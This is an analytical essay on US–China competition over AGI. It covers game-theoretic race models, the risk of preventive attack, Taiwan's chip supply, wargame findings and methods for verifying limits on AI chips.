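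Xi's recent statements have been more about access and influence than about AGI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he opposed letting any "one country" monopolise AI (South China Morning Post, *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI*, 2026). He also promoted open-source models and challenged American influence over the rules for AI (AsiaOne, *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, 2026), and promised more help to developing countries (ABC News, *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI*, 2026). Two months later, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Chinese officials were focused on spreading AI through the economy in ways they could monitor and steer.

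Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice". Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) connect the phrase to a long-standing Chinese story that the country suffered because it missed earlier technological revolutions. A government that tells this story might start racing if it became convinced that AGI was the next revolution. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in December 2025 that China might then take dangerous steps, because catching up gets harder the later a country starts.

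As of December 2026, companies are racing most clearly. The American government talks about winning but has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and the Chinese government is keeping its options open. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2026) cautioned against describing this as a simple or symmetric race. But China could join a race later, so it matters what incentives both governments would face if they took AGI seriously.

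### A model with two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models those incentives as a game between two countries. They choose at the same time whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. The model assumes that one of them will get AGI first. That country receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*, from using the technology later.

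If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. Acceleration by either country also harms both of them by an amount *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

When both are cautious, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating against a cautious rival pays only if

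(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the increase in the country's chance of winning, multiplied by how much better winning is than coming second. The right side is the danger the country creates for itself.

If one country is already accelerating, however, both will suffer *c* whatever the other does. The other country can raise its chance of winning from *x* to one half by accelerating too, without suffering any more, so in this model a country should always match an accelerating rival.

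Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left side of the inequality is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what each country can expect if the danger is below that threshold and if it is above.

| Choices | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

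With *c* = 10, a country gets 66 rather than 60 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 50 rather than 34 by accelerating against an accelerating one. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone would not keep either country to a promise of caution.

With *c* = 25, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets a payoff of only 51, so two cautious countries have no reason to change course. Two accelerating countries have no reason to either, since a country that became cautious alone would drop from 35 to 19. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and either outcome can last once both countries expect it.

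Caution is the better choice for a government when *r*, the probability that its rival will be cautious, is greater than 16/*c*. With *c* = 25, the government would have to be more than 64% sure that its rival will be cautious. With *c* = 100, it would only have to be more than 16% sure. More fear of AGI therefore makes cooperation easier, even if relations between the two governments don't improve.

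### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 16 comes from numbers chosen for illustration, and changing one of them at a time has large effects.

| Change to the example | Danger needed for mutual caution to hold |
|---|---|
| No change | More than 16 |
| Coming second means subjugation (*B* = −100) | More than 40 |
| Coming second is nearly as good as winning (*B* = 80) | More than 4 |
| Accelerating almost guarantees victory (*x* = 0.05) | More than 36 |
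| Accelerating hardly helps (*x* = 0.45) | More than 4 |

Officials who describe second place as subjugation can therefore turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 25, two governments could stay cautious if they believed *B*, the value of coming second, was 20, but not if they believed it was −100. If Chinese companies are right that they can follow the Americans cheaply, *B* is close to *A* and China has little reason to hurry.

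Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real but that he doubts AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. These views can be consistent even though a smaller prize lowers the threshold, because people who doubt that AGI will be decisive often also doubt that it will be catastrophic. If the gap between *A* and *B* were 40 instead of 80, the threshold would fall to 8, but two governments that put the danger at 5 would still race.

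The model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive whatever the countries do, and this assumption is more questionable than the numbers. "Caution" in the model means developing AGI more carefully, so the model can't be used to predict whether the countries would agree to stop.

The other assumption is that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If one accelerating country caused 25 units of harm and two caused 45, matching an accelerating rival would yield 15, less than the 19 from staying cautious. Caution would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no race. With harms of 10 and 30, each country would like to be the only one accelerating, but would rather back down than have both accelerate. This is a game of chicken, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic under their own assumptions. It becomes quite plausible if two careless projects are more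 dangerous than one.

### Why the approach of AGI can make restraint harder

Governments can reconsider their choices every few months, and repeated games often allow cooperation that a single game doesn't, because a country that might cheat has to think about how its rival will respond next time. This works only if nobody knows when the game will end. If both governments knew that AGI would arrive in exactly ten rounds, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Knowing that, neither would hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

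In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*. Until it arrives, the countries earn something from ordinary AI in every round. Call these earnings *C* for a country if both are cautious and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one strategy and keep to it, mutual caution holds when

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*).

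With *c* = 10, the last bracket is 16 − 10, or 6. Caution then has to yield over 0.67 more per round than acceleration if *p* is 0.9, and over 6 more if *p* is 0.5.

Acceleration offers a one-time expected gain of 6 when AGI arrives, so the extra earnings from caution have to add up to more than 6 before then. At *p* = 0.9 those earnings accumulate over nine rounds on average, but at *p* = 0.5 they accumulate over only one. If a government sees even odds of AGI within two years and reviews its strategy every six months, *p* is about 0.84, and caution would have to earn about 1.1 more per round than acceleration. If governments believe forecasts such as the November update by Lifland and colleagues, *p* falls and caution has to earn more per round.

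Caution might not be more profitable than speed, since companies usually make money by releasing better products sooner. Caution could earn more if rushed systems caused accidents and a public backlash, or if governments rewarded restraint with trade.

However, the approach of AGI makes restraint harder only when the danger is below the threshold. With *c* = 25, the last bracket is −9. Mutual caution then survives even if acceleration earns up to 1 more per round at *p* = 0.9, or up to 9 more at *p* = 0.5. As AGI gets closer, ordinary profits matter less and the consequences of AGI matter more, so two governments that feared those consequences enough would find it easier to hold back.

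Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If ordinary AI earns the same whatever the countries do, mutual caution then holds as long as

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With *c* = 10, this is true whenever the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 62.5%. The same two countries would race if they could choose only once. Over repeated rounds, however, a country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, and it starts the dangerous race either way.

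So a "round" is the time it takes a country to notice cheating and respond, which depends on verification. Cheating is a poor bet if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before the rival notices, but worthwhile if the chance is 70%. Under the grim trigger, a single false report of cheating would also start a permanent race, so real governments would want a response they could call off.

The repeated game has its own doubtful assumption, that *p* stays the same whether or not the countries accelerate. A joint slowdown would probably delay AGI. That would leave more time for safety research, a benefit the model leaves out, but it would also postpone the prize.

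### Can more information make a race more dangerous?

In an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger of a disaster rises as competing teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This gives reason to doubt that transparency would calm a race.

In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. In one example, two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

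If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. Cutting safety by 0.01 from there would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, but lower its chance of surviving a win from 50% to 49%, so it gains nothing.

Now suppose both capabilities are public and one team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the other team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.1. That would probably end in disaster, but the team considers losing just as bad, so it would take the chance. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. Two random capabilities differ by a third on average, so the leader's safety also averages a third, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Teams that know they are almost level take the biggest risks. A leader is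 safer than an uninformed team only when its lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

The level of hostility between teams also matters a great deal. If each team considered a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, uninformed teams would choose complete safety, but informed teams would still face an average disaster risk of about 42%.

This seems to contradict Sarah Kreps, who wants rivals to know how far the others have got, and Abraham and colleagues, who think better information would help countries cooperate. But the models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other's choices. In the RAND model, countries need to know whether their rival is being cautious so that they can reward caution and punish cheating.

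In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who checks a company's safety work will also learn a lot about its models. Governments currently get the less helpful kind much more easily. Anyone can read that Chinese models trail American ones by several months, but outsiders can't easily tell how much effort a laboratory puts into safety.

### Sabotage and shared danger

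Root's basic game, in which both countries choose sabotage, is a prisoner's dilemma, like the RAND model with *c* = 10. Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's version but can help in the version by Abraham and colleagues.

Repetition helps only if a country hurt by cheating can still retaliate. A wonder weapon or a successful preemptive strike, both of which Root adds in later versions, could take that ability away. A government that expected no next round would have little reason to be patient. The grim trigger avoids this problem because a country that cheats can win the prize but can't disarm anyone before AGI arrives.

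In both models, caution becomes worthwhile only when carrying on would hurt both countries. The shared risks that Root adds could support cooperation on nonproliferation, which is closer to the AI cartel than to a treaty capping both countries' most advanced systems. Both models show how large the shared danger must be to justify caution, but they can't be used to estimate how large it is.

### Companies, unequal countries and private fears

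The RAND model treats each country as one decision-maker that can direct its companies. In the United States, most AI investment is private. The federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

A company has weaker reasons for caution than a country does. If an accident did 25 units of harm to the world but the company that caused it bore only a tenth of that, the company would count the danger as 2.5. It would therefore accelerate for a much smaller prize than the one in the example. A race among American companies could also continue if China dropped out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams can increase the danger, particularly if taking risks affects who wins more than skill does.

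Companies can also influence what governments believe about the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, telling a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. More recently, as Rendall and colleagues note, Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but officials will probably overestimate the value of winning the race if they get their estimates from companies that profit when those estimates are high.

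The two countries are not equal either. Suppose *A* and *B* are still 100 and 20, and *c* is 10. The United States would win 80% of the time if both countries were cautious or both accelerated. By accelerating alone, it could raise its chance to 90%, while China could raise its own from 20% to 35%. Multiplying each increase by 80, the difference between *A* and *B*, gives a gain of 8 for the United States and 12 for China. Only China's gain is larger than *c*, so the United States would hold back if China did, but China would accelerate, and the United States would then have to accelerate too. The country that is behind can start the race because it has more to gain from taking risks.

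If a shortage of chips meant that acceleration could raise China's chance to only 25%, its gain would fall to 4, and neither country would want to accelerate first. Export controls could therefore make mutual caution easier, an argument their supporters seldom make. But the effect would disappear if the controls convinced Beijing that Washington planned to use its lead to subjugate China, because coming second would then look much worse.

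The model also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. If Washington puts *c* at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate, and Washington will follow despite its fears. Sheehan's description of Chinese thinking makes such a disagreement plausible. He told Thompson that Americans interpret every safety incident as a sign of whether AGI is close, whereas China's political leaders don't start from that interpretation. And if Chinese companies expect Americans to solve alignment for them, they may see less danger in moving fast.

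Even governments that agree can race if neither knows that the other agrees. Suppose both privately put *c* at 25, but each sees only a 50% chance that the other will be cautious. Caution is then worth 39.5 on average and acceleration 43, so both accelerate and each gets 35 instead of the 60 it would get if both were cautious. Each would then take the other's acceleration as proof that its doubts were justified.

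Saying "we are worried too" might not be enough to prevent this, because a government that wasn't worried would have reason to say the same to get its rival to slow down. Beijing would have more reason to believe Washington if the United States did something only a worried government would do, such as delaying a valuable model or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Such steps require sacrifices that a government only half convinced of the danger may not make.

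## Would a country that is falling behind attack?

A government that can't trust its rival's assurances may think about attacking while it still has a good chance of winning. But war harms even the winner, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gives reasons why they sometimes fail. One is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so both may expect to win. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't make a binding promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now, however much the growing state offers today.

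Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival as the shift happens. An intelligence explosion could shift power too quickly for that.

### A simple case

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of *N* periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for all the remaining periods, and each side pays a one-time cost *k*. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning if it fights in the first period, but only a 20% chance if it waits. Fighting now is worth

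0.5*N* − *k*.

To avoid war, the rising state can offer its rival at most the whole first-period prize, which is worth 1. After that, it only has to offer what its weakened rival could get by fighting, which is 0.2(*N* − 1) − *k*, or nothing if that is below zero. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 plus that amount to the rival.

| Case | War now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods, cost 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
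| Ten periods, cost 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Ten periods, cost 8 | −3 | 1.0 |
| A hundred periods, cost 8 | 42 | 12.8 |
| Ten periods, cost 0.2, and the chance of winning falls by only 5 points a period until it reaches 20% | 4.8 | 4.85 |

A generous offer today makes up for the declining state's later weakness if there are only two periods, because it is weak for just one of them. With ten periods, it is weak for nine, and no single offer is large enough to compensate. An even split throughout would give each side 5, more than the 4.8 each can expect from war. But the declining state knows that the rising state would have reason to break that agreement in the second period.

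At a war cost of 8, which represents nuclear retaliation, the declining state would rather get nothing than fight. In the ten-period case, it prefers war whenever the cost is below 4, so it may still find an attack attractive if it expects the cost to be low.

The case with a hundred periods shows why it is dangerous for states to believe that an advantage will be permanent. Expected losses from war that easily deter an attack over ten periods don't deter one over a hundred. This case exaggerates the danger for nuclear powers, because a nuclear war would ruin a country for many periods, so the losses would grow with *N* too. In the last case, the declining state ends up just as weak as in the others, but it declines slowly enough that peace remains the better choice in every period.

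The declining state might also doubt that the shift will happen. With ten periods and a cost of 0.2, it would attack if it thought the chance of the shift was more than about 19%. That threshold rises to 33% at a cost of 3 and 83% at a cost of 3.9. A government that expects heavy retaliation therefore needs much better evidence before it attacks.

The model leaves out important factors. Governments can choose sabotage, which is less destructive than war but may only delay the rival. They have allies and domestic opponents, and they may be wrong about their chances. The model also ignores the risk of losing control of AGI, which could leave both sides without the prize.

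Most importantly, the rising state in the model can offer only today's prize, while a real state could hand over something that keeps its value, such as a large stock of chips or a vote in a joint project. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would address the problem directly. But that might come too late, because a declining state would want to attack before its rival had AGI.

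### When would an attack be most likely?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how these pressures apply to AGI. Burdette and Demelash later published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In their framework, the likelihood of an attack depends on what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A leader who expects the rival to make extortionate demands once it is stronger has less reason to value peace.

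The risk of attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that they could use force without starting the general war they feared, according to extracts from the study quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

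Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, so the leading country may be more likely to attack than the one falling behind.

The simple model suggests why. Suppose a country with a monopoly on AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war now, but only a 50% chance once its rival catches up. With ten periods, it would prefer war at any cost below 8, while the threshold for the declining state in the original example was 4. It would also know what its AGI can do, whereas a country that is behind has to act on a forecast. A monopolist might still hold back if it expected its lead to keep growing, because it would have no decline to prevent.

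The United States could consider attacking for either reason. Jacob Stokes has written that in some circumstances Washington should consider striking the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, possibly before China finished developing it. He adds that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also convince them that they must attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by overselling AGI.

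### What earlier rivals did

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that attacked out of desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer and was building a navy that Japan could never match. Japanese leaders did not expect to conquer the United States, but they thought that their chances would only decline and that peace would be worse than war, so they started what became a disastrous war.

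Like the oil embargo on Japan, American chip controls deny a rival something it needs to keep up. But Japan's fleet would have run out of fuel, while China can make some chips itself and already has many others. Japan also didn't have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

Attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons more closely resemble an attack on an AI project. In 1963, the Kennedy administration considered using force against China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it. The Soviet Union showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the following year. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked Americans how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked the sites, even though China's arsenal was still small.

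Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons and couldn't do much to retaliate. Iraq then expanded its nuclear work in secret, so the attack may have delayed its program less than it seemed to.

These cases suggest that governments consider preventive attacks much more often than they carry them out, and that the target's ability to retaliate matters a great deal. Still, nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers at several airfields, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose from provoking Russia than China would have from provoking the United States in peacetime.

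### Would China want to attack?

Mueller argues that AI would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and deterrence failed. Most writing about AI and war concentrates on the motive. Yet over the past 80 years, rivals have had plenty of motives to fight and have rarely done so. Mueller sees no obvious reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

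China may not have a motive to attack. If it is content to be a fast follower, spying would serve it better than an attack, which would destroy the research it hopes to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI owned by a private company.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote another chapter in the same collection, add that nobody will be sure how large a lead is or how long it will last. They think this uncertainty makes dramatic attacks less tempting. A very frightened government might still attack in case its rival's lead turned out to be permanent, but it would be accepting a high risk of war on weak evidence.

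Fearon also doubts that a government would plan a nuclear first strike because AI had improved its chances. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Hacking might even make leaders a little more cautious, since a general who suspects that an enemy has hacked the army's computers will be less confident in any complicated operation.

Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack under three approaches.

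| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Makes the attack less likely to work | The defender pays in advance, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
| Threaten and respond | Makes the attack more costly | The threat means little if nobody can tell who attacked |
| Reassure and reward | Makes peace more attractive | A promise can be broken, and suspicions change slowly |

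Protection works only if a state loses something by attacking. If a state would lose 0.1 by launching a cyberattack and gain 10 if it succeeded, the attack is worth trying at any chance of success above 1%. A state that conceals its role may also escape punishment, although an attack small enough to conceal will usually do less damage.

Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough to deter an attack either. A country that is losing the race might willingly give up its weaker AI projects to destroy its rival's stronger ones. To deter it credibly, the rival would have to threaten something else it values, which makes escalation more likely.

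Reassurance has to overcome years of suspicion. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. *Demonstrating Restraint* finds that it would be hard to reassure a rival that felt certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. It would be easier to reassure a rival that was merely worried, which the paper considers the more realistic case. The United States would only have to ease the rival's fears enough to make attacking look worse than waiting.

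Protecting data centres can conflict with reassuring a rival, as in the debate over MAIM. Mueller thinks resilience and better ways to trace attacks have fewer drawbacks, because neither threatens anyone else much. He assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, governments may not have time to put many of these measures in place.

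### Taiwan's chip factories

China could also slow American AI without attacking the United States, by cutting off the advanced chips that Taiwan makes for Nvidia and others. An article in Lawfare argues that this gives China another reason to move against the island sooner. China would still decide mainly on political grounds, but an offensive might both achieve unification and put it on equal terms with the United States in AI.

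For China, stopping Taiwan's chip production has an advantage over bombing data centres in Virginia, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. China would not have to capture the factories intact, since a blockade of chip exports or fuel imports could be enough. China also loses less when production stops if American export controls already keep it from buying the best chips.

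But China would still suffer badly. Its factories use huge numbers of less advanced chips, many of them from Taiwan, and a war would disrupt its trade in almost everything else. The United States might join the fighting even without a treaty. China could therefore end up at war with the United States while trying to prevent an American AI monopoly, even if it left American data centres alone.

The timing would also have to be right. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so losing Taiwan would do little to stop a project that was months from AGI. It would matter much more if reaching AGI took several more years and far more hardware.

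As new chip factories in the United States replace more of Taiwan's production, China has less to gain from cutting off the island. Until then, however, Beijing may see its opportunity disappearing. This is the commitment problem again, because Washington can't easily promise to keep depending on Taiwan just to reassure China.

### What players do in exercises

Nobody can observe how governments would behave just before AGI, so researchers ask people to act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours, that the game's facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

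In the tabletop version of the game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then works out the results of all their choices at once. A technology chart shows which discoveries lead to which applications. Teams try to build up their budgets and their diplomatic, military and cyber power.

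In races, the players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, with the losing bloc attacking to stop the other from deploying "radically transformative AI". Players also used force earlier in some games, mostly over Taiwan, but Taiwan didn't determine how the games ended. Damage to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

Other findings make the losing side's fear look less justified. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, leaving no single winner. Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common moves in every game, which would help a trailing team keep up. A player might therefore have attacked to prevent a monopoly that was not going to happen.

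Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now regard guarantees of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. Such guarantees are close to the sovereignty guarantee that Aarne and Petrie describe, and they would address the commitment problem if states could find a way to enforce them. In the games, players found it hard to trust each other even after signing agreements, and they often cheated.

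These findings rest on what three senior facilitators recalled under structured questioning by an independent specialist. The findings describe what tended to happen in the games and can't be turned into a probability of war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Every game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so the results provide little evidence about whether a race would begin.

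RAND's "Day After" exercises focus on a narrower question, what the United States should do in the first hours of a crisis. Girven, who works on them at RAND, reported 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Together they took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which implies about 13 players a session. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders took part. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

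RAND ran one of the scenarios, Two Moonshots, six times. Predd and colleagues write that a player acting as national security adviser leads a discussion of what to recommend to the president. American intelligence first reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

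Players had to judge whether either claim was believable. They often suggested investing more and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster, and some wanted to give companies access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed about how much harm would follow if China reached AGI first. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage favoured aggressive measures, which might have made a crisis with China less stable.

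Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. RAND's main findings don't mention any player calling for a military strike. That fits the conclusion that an attack is unlikely, but six sessions are too few to show much, and the players were reacting to a Chinese plan, not to an AGI that China already had.

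Players in the same session disagreed even though they had all received the same news, which supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly how long a first-mover advantage would last. Without that assessment, a president's decision might depend on which adviser was most persuasive.

RAND's other scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Across the series, players have dealt with economic disruption, cyber shocks, rogue AI agents and geopolitical flashpoints. Girven says the aim is to prepare people for decisions they may face, not to predict what will happen. Players may discover, for example, that nobody knows who has the authority to inspect a company's AI, and officials can fix that before a real crisis.

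### From players to governments

A player may order an attack just to see what happens, because no lives are at stake. Real leaders have weeks of advice, generals who may object, and citizens who would suffer the retaliation. Games also compress years into an afternoon, which may make a rival's progress feel more sudden than it would in reality. These differences could make players more aggressive than governments. But players don't feel the fear, exhaustion or humiliation that might push a real leader into war.

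American players may also make different decisions than Chinese leaders would. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one American party to a president of the other. Playing China's leader convincingly is presumably harder. RAND's Two Moonshots avoids the problem by asking players only for American decisions, so it can't show how Beijing would respond.

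Involving real officials helps with some of this. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats that the think tank led in July 2026 with members of two House of Representatives committees. These members know better than most researchers how Congress would react to an attack, though they would not order a strike themselves.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run in 2023 as a randomised trial, in which players faced rivals with different levels of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose, which is evidence against the idea that better AI automatically makes a rival more frightening. But the trial concerned AI as a military tool, and a government might react very differently to an AI it expected to end the rivalry for good.

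Researchers could use the same method to test Burdette and Demelash's argument. They could tell some teams that a rival's AGI would give it a permanent advantage and tell others that they would catch up within a year, then compare how often each group attacked. They could also vary how damaging retaliation would be and whether the team was ahead or behind. The results would show whether people respond to these conditions as the theory predicts, though not what Xi Jinping or an American president would do.

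## Could each side check that the other is holding back?

A government that fears a rival's AGI has less reason to attack if it can see that the rival has stopped short of building one. This depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Verification also determines how long a party can cheat before anyone reacts. In the RAND model of the race, the cheating party gains only if AGI arrives within that time.

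An inspector would want to know how many AI chips a country has, where they are, what they are running and what its laboratories have learned. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so counting them is fairly easy. Finding them is harder, because their owners can sell, move or smuggle them. Establishing what they are running is harder still, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a new model, running an existing one or forecasting the weather. What a laboratory has learned is the hardest to check, because it may be only a few ideas in its researchers' heads.

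Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from any country can check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can measure what an AI model will do, so most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with the chips.

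| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain records | New chips and their first owners | Older, resold or smuggled chips | Moderately, mostly for companies | Many records exist, but no shared registry |
| Satellites and power-use monitoring | Large data centres | Small or hidden ones, and what any of them is running | Barely for satellites, more for electricity records | Satellites work now, but power records need cooperation |
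| On-site inspection | What declared sites contain and roughly what they do | Undeclared sites and well-disguised work | Very | Familiar methods, but no agreement to use them |
| Hardware that reports or limits its workload | What each chip has run | Chips without the hardware, or with tampered hardware | Very at first, less once both sides trust it | Prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Very, for the people involved | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

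### Counting and finding the chips

A registry would follow each new chip from the factory to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. For example, only three companies make the memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Such data can reveal a flow of chips without showing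 where the chips ended up.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server could check a report by timing the chip's reply. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips, through such signals, inspections or company statements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia representatives told him they could do it.

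IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia will make some foreign cloud companies confirm the location of its chips. These checks enforce American export controls, so they would do little to reassure Beijing. An agreement between the United States and China would need location reports from Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and a registry that both governments could read.

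Each side can photograph the other's data centres by satellite without permission. Epoch AI finds and measures data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In November it estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2's computing power at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, so Horinger has the equivalent of about 105,000. Outsiders can estimate the size of a major Chinese facility, though the Chinese government wasn't trying to hide this one.

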